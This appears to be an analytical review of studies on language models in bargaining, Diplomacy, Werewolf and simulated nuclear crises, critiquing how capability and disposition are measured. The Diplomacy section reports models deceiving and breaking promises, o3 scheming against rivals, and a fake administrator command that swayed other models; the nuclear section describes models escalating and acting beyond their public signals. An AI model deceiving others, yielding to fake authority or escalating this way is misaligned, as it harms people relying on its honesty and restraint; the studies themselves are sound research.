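When a model negotiates with a copy of itself, the total surplus shows whether it finds good deals but not whether it gives too much away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides a clear example.

In one study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for every other color. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in total. Groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of a custom program then played from the same starting positions. The custom program used Bayesian updating to infer the other players' values from what they accepted.

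In the version with three colors, the GPT-4o groups captured 62% of the possible gains and the human groups 59%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss. The other copies usually accepted.

Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.90 to you and $0.20 to its owner, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both of you. If you give one green chip for the blue one, you gain $0.40 and the owner gains $0.30. If you give two, you lose $0.10 and the owner gains $0.80. The total gain is $0.70 either way. GPT-4o traded only with copies of itself, so whatever one copy gave away went to another, and the group's score did not fall.

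The Bayesian program did best, capturing 74% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colors. It asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused. Qian and colleagues did not have the groups play each other, but GPT-4o would probably have lost a lot by being generous to a player who bargained this way.

The researchers also tried two newer models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left them out because neither model could reliably propose valid trades. Newer models do not always follow the rules of an unfamiliar game better than older ones.

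### Stronger models against weaker ones

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how differences in ability between the two sides affect the outcome. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, using LMArena scores to measure general capability. The models divided up items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models created more joint value, but they also took more of it from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

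The weaker side can therefore end up worse off even when the total surplus grows. Suppose a stronger model represents the designer in the website deal and finds the early-delivery trade, which raises the surplus from $3,000 to $4,500. If the model then claims 80% of that for the designer, the company is left with $900, less than the $1,000 it had before.

Giving models more tokens for reasoning did not reliably improve their bargaining, though it helped GPT-5 a great deal in chess. Perhaps longer reasoning helps more with calculating what follows from a move than with guessing what the other side will accept.

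Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also found that stronger models create more value, but not that they always claim more of it. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew something about future demand that the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The prompts included all the payoff formulas, so the models did not have to work out the economics themselves.

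The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Each developer's strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. The weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. The nine models span roughly three generations, but these figures compare tiers of capability, so they do not show how much of the difference came from newer releases.

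Those surplus figures ignore the cost of delay. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 under equilibrium play, and the experiment's delay costs used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. The strongest models took half a round longer than the weakest. If each extra round costs about the same, that half round would cost them 5 to 10 percentage points, which could cancel most or all of their 7.9-point advantage.

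The split of the surplus depended more on a model's developer than on its capability. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller against the other developers' best models, keeping 27% of the surplus. Among models from the same developer, the stronger one tended to get more. For example, when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

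The two studies are compatible if capability helps on average but models from different developers also differ in how hard they bargain in each role. In Liang and Xu's experiment, though, the patience that the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the division. A company that upgraded its model and rewrote its prompt at the same time could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the prompt.

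### A study that found no improvement

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), by contrast, report in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models do not negotiate better, and that models fix on extreme prices whatever the circumstances. In their experiment, a buyer who can pay up to $235,000 negotiates over a house with a seller who will accept no less than $225,000. Each of four models negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of people in an earlier study.

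| | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

The choice of models explains much of the conflict with PieArena. Shah and colleagues tested four small models, all released within nine months of each other and before GPT-5. None came out after the improvement that Zhu and colleagues found. The only model in both studies, o4-mini, did poorly in both, and PieArena's older models also created less value than people, so the results agree for the period the studies share.

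The measures are also very different. Every price between $225,000 and $235,000 creates the same $10,000 of surplus, and when a model plays both sides, whatever it loses as the seller it gains as the buyer. The experiment therefore cannot show that a model earns more or less than another. Shah and colleagues instead compared the shape of the offers with people's, by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

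offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total movement, a is the speed of concessions and c sets their timing. The curve gives a rigidity index of 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. If a is 1 and a negotiation lasts five rounds, the index is 0.74, meaning that most concessions come in a burst lasting about a quarter of the talks. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

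A higher or lower score does not in itself mean better bargaining. The curve has four adjustable numbers, and most negotiations lasted only five or six rounds, so there is little data to fit it to. The study's "anchor", d, is not quite an opening offer. For human buyers it was $230,500, more than the median price they finally paid. A buyer who sticks to the seller's minimum price is not making a mistake if the seller gives in. The clearer failure is the seller's, since GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers typically gave up the entire surplus.

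Shah and colleagues also varied how strong each side's position was. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, and a weak one had to sell during a recession. But their prompts gave both sellers the same minimum price, and a better BATNA should raise that minimum. They also gave strong and weak buyers the same target of $225,000, so a buyer who opened there was following instructions. They had no human results for these scenarios, so they could not show that people would have adapted better.

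When the prompt included details of the house, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, even though a strong seller should get the higher price. This result doesn't depend on the choice of curve or index. Shah and colleagues therefore have good evidence that some small models of early 2025 responded badly to bargaining power, but little evidence about whether later generations improved.

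### Closing deals and getting good terms

A better test of progress would use recent models, score what each one earns and give them all the same opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built such a test, TERMS-Bench, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The opponent is a program with a hidden reservation price, degree of urgency and bargaining style. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 price negotiations, using their highest reasoning setting where they had one. In about a third of the negotiations, no price was within both sides' limits, and the models almost never agreed to a deal in these cases.

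The next table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. The overall score is the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the surplus in completed deals. For comparison, the table includes a simple rule in which each offer moves 30% of the remaining distance to the reservation price.

| | Deals reached | Share of surplus in those deals | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
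| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Simple 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

GPT-4o-mini, which was also in Shah and colleagues' study, did worse than the simple rule. Every newer model did much better, which is strong evidence of improvement since 2024, although GPT-4o-mini is much smaller than most of the others. About 55% of the improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 came from closing more deals and 45% from better terms, calculated in the same way as the split for the chess results.

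The latest models already close almost as many deals as they can, so further progress has to come from better terms. GPT-5.5 got better terms than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. Even Opus 4.6 earned only 76% of what a program with full knowledge of how the opponent works would have earned.

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, ranked first on deal rate but had the lowest overall score of the recent models because it accepted poor prices.

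In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, five frontier models played each other as both buyer and seller in 15,000 price negotiations. The model that took the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. The best strategy was to open with an aggressive offer, concede gradually and be patient. A seller who starts high and comes down slowly can sell at a high price to a buyer who is willing to pay it, and still reach a deal with one who isn't. The most accommodating model conceded quickly, and as a buyer it got the smallest share and the fewest deals. Conceding early does not seem to make a deal more likely when the opponent is another language model.

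The tournament compares models of about the same age, so it is better evidence of what good bargaining looks like than of how models' bargaining has changed. The stronger models did about equally well with cheap and expensive items. The weaker ones did well only with expensive items, where the bargaining zone was wide enough to make up for their mistakes. As in the card games, an easy test would have missed part of the difference between stronger and weaker models.

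Bergemann and colleagues also report that frontier models sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than walking away. The strongest models in the supply-chain study never did this, so even the basic ability to refuse such deals may depend on the opponent and the prompt.

### Reading the other side

TERMS-Bench, which tested much newer models, gives some support to Shah and colleagues' complaint that models fail to infer the other side's position. After each round, the models estimated the opponent's reservation price, urgency and style. No frontier model's estimates became more accurate over ten rounds. Every model also earned less, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, when the opponent's messages contained honest hints about its style than when they contained none. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

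TERMS-Bench gave some of the models extra information to find out where they went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, but when it learned the actual traits, it did at least as well as the program used as the standard of optimal play. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of information.

The card games showed a similar pattern. In both settings, the stronger models choose well when they are given a description of their opponent, but still have trouble acting well under uncertainty. An adviser in a real negotiation does not get such a description.

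## Diplomacy, Werewolf and other games of talk and alliance

In negotiations among three or more players, two can form a coalition against another, which can't happen when there are only two sides. Each player has to judge whose promises to trust and when breaking a promise is worth the consequences. Researchers test these skills with games in which the players talk to each other before they act.

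The board game Diplomacy is the best known of these. Seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centers, and the first to hold 18 wins. Each turn starts with private, non-binding talks. Everyone then writes secret orders, which take effect at the same time. There are no dice or cards. Every army or fleet has a strength of 1, and a neighboring unit can add 1 by supporting it. A lone attacker therefore can't dislodge a lone defender, and players often need another power's support to advance.

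### Cicero

Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered it in 40 games of an online league without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of talks per turn, which the researchers suspect helped Cicero's occasional mistakes go unnoticed.

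Cicero does not belong on a trend line for general models, because a separate planning engine chose its moves. The language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters and further training on messages from about 40,000 human games, mainly turned the engine's plans into messages. To predict another player's move, the engine started from what people usually do after a similar conversation and then gave more weight to moves that would benefit that player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move a is proportional to

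τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the move, Q(a) is its expected value to the player and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose a neighbor promises to withdraw, and people who promise this withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If attacking is worth 0.1 more than withdrawing and λ is 0.05, the weight on attacking rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The engine then expects an attack 65% of the time. Cicero could discount a promise in this way without judging whether the message was a lie.

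According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. If they are right, Cicero's results are even weaker evidence of what a language model can do by talking.

### General models without a planning engine

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets an ordinary language model play the whole game, including the talks, without any Diplomacy training. Their main change was to the description of the board, which lists each unit's neighboring territories, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centers left to capture, with the shortest path to each. The prompt also includes legal moves, the model's private diary and its ratings of the other powers, from enemy to ally. With this help, a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match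 for about $1. Because the software does some of the map-reading, the test measures the model's judgment with that help.

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, until the game year 1925. The score is

years survived + supply centers held + years remaining at a win

with years apparently counted from 1900. A model that survived to 1925 with only France's three original centers would score 28, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centers would score 53. The table gives the average scores from the August 2025 preprint.

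| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally scored higher, and scores had a 0.65 correlation with LMArena's measure of general ability. But the test can't rank the top six models, because their margins of error overlap. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.9 points more than Llama 3.3 70B, from the previous generation, which could easily be chance. Twenty games with o3 cost about $250, and halving its margin of error would take about four times as many games. The rules involve no luck, but results vary a lot because they depend on what six other players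 do.

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The models had to work out for themselves how to support another power's units, because the prompt did not list those orders. In the preprint, Duffy and colleagues report that most models gave more invalid orders as they gained units, while o3's invalid orders barely increased. Many models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to stay put more than half the time. Stronger models attacked more, and more of their attacks succeeded. As in chess, the better scores reflect both fewer rule errors and better choices.

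Prompts made at least as much difference as the choice of model. When the researchers told the models to play aggressively and gave more examples of support orders, Mistral-Small's share of stay-put orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games in ten instead of three.

### Replaying key moments

Full matches use many tokens, so Duffy and colleagues also replayed single turns between 30 and 120 times each, using about one-eightieth as many. Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list, explained support with twelve examples and left out earlier orders. Models tended to copy their previous orders, which may be why leaving them out helped.

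In another replay, the researchers tested persuasion by setting up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy and giving Turkey one round of talks to improve those relationships. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved almost nothing. Lies worked 11% of the time, and apologies also did much better than the appeals. A fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, worked 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success without the fake command. The researchers tried no other target, so these results depend on how easily Mistral-Small can be fooled.

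Being good at making friends did not clearly help a model win. In games with talks, other powers liked o3 much better than Kimi K2, but o3 scored only 0.65 points more. Without talks, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. That is possible, but the margins of error in games with talks are so wide that a 3.1-point lead could have gone undetected there.

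They also had GPT-4o identify promises in the messages of four models and check them against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke promises to stay neutral least often, at 10% to 30%, but broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support. Some of these broken promises were probably failures to write a valid order rather than betrayals, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise and support orders were the ones that models most often got wrong.

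Models do sometimes deceive each other deliberately. In June 2025 the online publication Every streamed Diplomacy matches among 18 models, seven at a time. o3 was the most successful player, largely because it deceived the others. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes o3 scheming against other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often preferred peace to victory. These matches show how models behave in such a game, but they don't measure how much better o3 was, because the result depended on which six opponents a model met.

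Duffy and colleagues describe two Diplomacy games that show how much opponents matter. Playing France, Kimi K2 threatened Devstral-Small's Italy and invaded even after Italy had done everything it asked. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it agreed to give up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia kept attacking and eliminated it. Kimi K2 would look like a ruthless strategist if ranked on games like the first, but a poor one if ranked on games like the second.

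### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. They eliminate one villager each night, and by day all the surviving players discuss who the werewolves are and vote someone out. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early version for language models, had eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer who can learn other players' roles, and a doctor who can protect someone from the werewolves.

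In Game Arena's version, models play on both sides, so the score, called an Equilibrium Rating, combines skill at deceiving others with skill at catching deception. Adding near-copies of a model to the pool can distort Elo ratings, and equilibrium-based ratings are generally designed to stay the same when this happens.

In the ranking of January 22, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly credits them with noticing when players' votes contradicted their statements and using this to win over teammates. He compares them with the Gemini 2.5 generation at chess, but not at this game. By early April the newer GPT-5.4 had taken first place, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), an AI benchmark newsletter. The succession of leaders is consistent with steady improvement but does not show how large the improvement was.

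When ratings include margins of error, differences between recent generations are hard to detect. On Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for another game of hidden roles, GPT-5.2 is rated 1630 ± 61 and GPT-5.4 is rated 1681 ± 53, both at low effort. The 51-point gap is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 81. GPT-5.5 is rated 1697 ± 70, almost the same as GPT-5.2 at medium effort.

Small samples are a common problem. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models played Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair. If one model wins seven of ten, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. On the Elo scale, the model could be anywhere from about 70 points behind its opponent to 370 points ahead.

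### When other players' errors decide the ranking

A competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference showed how much rule errors can affect such rankings. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organizers' analysis, covers 944 agents from 76 teams in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, players can talk before each round. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board. Secret Mafia is a six-player game similar to Werewolf.

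| Game | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation and recorded no error, so the 0% does not mean that the agents played flawlessly. In Codenames, by contrast, an illegal clue ended the game at once.

The next table shows how this affected three leading small-model entries, each of which played 69 games of Codenames. The last column is an estimate of how often each would have won if it had won only half of its error-free games, assuming that a team wins when its opponents give an illegal clue.

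| Team | Ended by own error | Ended by opponent's error | No error | Estimated wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 4 | 34 | 31 | 72% |
| STARS | 17 | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| RLGaming | 6 | 36 | 27 | 72% |

In2AI could therefore have finished 17 percentage points ahead of STARS without being any better at giving or interpreting clues.

The effect was even stronger in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's agent, which ranked first among the small models, made an error in only four of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129. Of these opponent errors, 61 ended the game. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to twelve, which left little time for deception or deduction. The organizers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly measured who survived other players' errors. They consider the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma more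 reliable. In Colonel Blotto, the top three small-model entries made no errors in 446 games and gained from an opponent's error in only six.

Opponents also changed during the competition. The share of Codenames games with an error fell from 85.4% in the open stage to 38.6% in the final. An agent that played exactly as before would have won fewer games through opponents' errors, so its results could have got worse. Comparisons of model generations in a live arena have the same problem.

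The strongest general model did not always win. In the division with no size limit, an eight-billion-parameter model that In2AI trained on the games came first across Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, ahead of GPT-5, which was only prompted. In Secret Mafia, several teams found that models were reluctant to lie when they played the mafia. Part of any improvement by later models in this game could therefore come from a greater willingness to lie rather than a better ability to read other players.

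Testers can correct for some of this by scoring errors and play separately. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* does this for 57 models across about 38,000 two-player matches, some with human players. It estimates how likely a game is to end early because of timeouts or repeated invalid moves, and then who wins the games that end properly.

### Playing with people

Cicero's 2022 league is still the main comparison with people in a game of alliances. The lack of later comparisons matters more here than in chess or two-player poker, where a strategy that is unbeatable in theory works against any opponent. An alliance depends on whether others understand a player's signals and want to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier trained a program by having it play against itself. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people,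 even without talking, because it had not learned how people expect an ally to behave.

Language models are trained on a great deal of human conversation, so they may adapt to people better than that program did. But success at persuading other models is weak evidence of this. A fake system command worked on Mistral-Small 31% of the time, but it would persuade few people to change sides.

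## Simulated military and nuclear crises

Most studies of language models in simulated military crises record what the models choose, not whether the choices were wise, so they are mainly evidence about disposition. There is no way to grade crisis decisions as an engine grades chess moves or as software scores deals from payoffs fixed in advance. Experts disagree about what a government should do in a crisis, and nobody can rerun a real one to see where a different choice would have led. A few games do have a winner, but the result depends on what the designer chose to reward.

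### Eight nations and a menu of actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first such tests. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations, each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 days, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarized the consequences for all the nations. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios.

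They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave each action a score of

2^x − 4

where x is 1 for de-escalation and 6 for nuclear escalation. The six scores are −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60, so it takes 30 peaceful gestures to cancel one nuclear strike. A nation's score for a day is the sum over its actions. The table gives the averages for the neutral scenario, which starts without any attack.

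| | Escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |

GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 in all three scenarios. This comparison between generations is fair because both models had the same prompts and scoring. But GPT-4 Base, a version not trained on human feedback, scored almost as high as GPT-3.5 and often used nuclear weapons. It explained one strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The base model's prompt left out the record of past actions, so its scores are not exactly comparable. Still, training after the first stage can evidently change a model's behavior about as much as a new generation does.

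The score is also a flawed measure of aggression. Because it adds up actions, a model that takes fewer actions gets a lower score. Llama 2 took fewer than half as many actions as GPT-3.5 and had the lowest score in the table, but a larger share of its actions were violent.

Rivera and colleagues did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so GPT-4's restraint might have served its nations better or worse than GPT-3.5's aggression.

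Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and changed its settings and prompt. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01, which makes the output less random, cut the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, a prompt change of fewer than 50 words, asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score from 6.37 to 2.76, a drop of 57%. In the original study, the score fell by a similar proportion, 53%, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

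Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting it to escalate more than the models in the original study because it had less safety training. But its escalation score before any changes was below GPT-4's, so the test was probably easier than they intended. They acknowledge that they cannot use their framework to tell whether a nation that escalated less was more successful in meeting its own objectives.

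### Models and national-security experts

When a test has no correct answer, researchers can compare models with people who know the subject. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a war game designed to have no best action. In it, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to a carrier group and avoid escalation. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

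GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, writing the discussion among six players and then the team's choices. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. (This means only that the statistics showed no clear difference for those actions.)

By that count, the models became less like experts with each release. But the oldest, GPT-3.5, was also the most confrontational. It was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels, and it fired more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The count gives firing the same weight as any other action.

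The order is different on another measure. After a first move that calmed the situation, human teams made an aggressive second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The clearest difference was in the discussions, where the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to disagree. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's actions. A planner would therefore have learned almost nothing from such a simulation about how different leaders might react.

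Nobody scored the experts' decisions either, so a model could resemble the experts without giving good advice, or differ from them because its advice was better.

### A nuclear crisis with a winner

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a game in which one side wins. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six times and each model played itself once, making 21 matches and 329 turns.

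On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They picked from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only descriptions, but each option also had a hidden value:

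| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to start line |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort |
| 125 | Nuclear signaling |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A threat to attack cities counted for less until either side had used a nuclear weapon. A lead of five points won the match. Four of the seven scenarios also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps higher, and only the side that took the action knew when this was an accident.

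Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 matches (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. He counts every option from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use, including two that only threaten a strategic strike, so the number of matches with an actual nuclear strike could be slightly lower.

The simulated crises reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and an accident escalated it to strategic nuclear war.

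No model ever made a concession. The models used none of the eight options below zero, and the mildest action that any of them took, a return to the start line, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede, because a concession could only lose territory and the game had no reward for peace.

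The deadlines had a large effect on who won. The next table leaves out the matches that models played against themselves.

| | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

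Twelve matches per model are too few to establish which model was strongest. The reversal in GPT-5.2's results under deadlines is more striking. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time. Its highest action in each match also rose, from a median of 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. One deadline prompt said that success required decisive nuclear action, and another said that "all options must be considered." But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, where the prompt contained no such encouragement, so the deadline itself probably mattered.

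### Skill and disposition in the nuclear game

Payne concludes that the models are sophisticated strategists. The win rates are weak evidence for this because the rules rewarded escalation. The same model, GPT-5.2, lost when it held back and won when it escalated.

The change could still reflect some skill. On the last turn of the mineral contest, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind and would have no later turn to recover. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A player who cares only about winning should take a risk at that point, much as a selfish player should defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. A government that also cared about the aftermath would have good reason not to strike.

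The forecasts are better evidence of skill, since a model can predict well whether it is aggressive or not. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude was within 50 points 66% of the time, but all the conventional military and diplomatic options lie between 0 and 100, so always predicting 50 would also come within 50 points whenever the opponent used one of them. Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, would show how much skill the forecasts required.

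Some of the worst forecasts came at decisive moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn match, Claude was about one point from victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another match, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

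Payne also finds evidence of skill in how the models managed their credibility. When Claude acted at low levels of the escalation ladder, its action matched its signal 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

Part of the pattern comes from how Payne measured it. He counted a signal and an action as matching if they were within 50 points. Near the bottom of the ladder, a model can go several steps beyond its signal and still match, while between 200 and 500 a single step counts as a mismatch. He also grouped the turns by the action taken, and high actions are naturally more likely to exceed their signals.

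It is also unclear whether the signals could deceive an opponent about the current turn. Payne describes them as a channel for communication within a turn, but he also writes that neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. In that case, a false signal could affect only the sender's reputation on later turns. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the models' nuclear actions.

No older models played this game, so its results can't show a trend across generations. Payne sees similar personalities in the three developers' earlier models, which he had tested in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but that was a different game with different stakes.

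### The same models under other conditions

GPT-5.2 was included in two other 2026 tests of nuclear decision-making, with very different results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear power on the last round of a ten-round contest against a country that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and GPT-5.2 recommended it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and the scenario. One of these scenarios was one in which its side was certain to win without launching.

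In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% of its answers. GLM did so in 23%, and the rates for the other six models, including GPT-5.2, were between these two.

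The same model almost always launched in one test and rarely even threatened to in another. In Payne's game, it behaved either way depending on the scenario. Anyone who calls a model cautious or aggressive therefore needs to say which test they mean.

The benchmark also measured consistency by asking each model every prompt five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Fairly consistent models can still score this low, because a model that gave its usual answer 84% of the time would give five identical answers only about 42% of the time. Even so, a single run per scenario can easily misrepresent a model.

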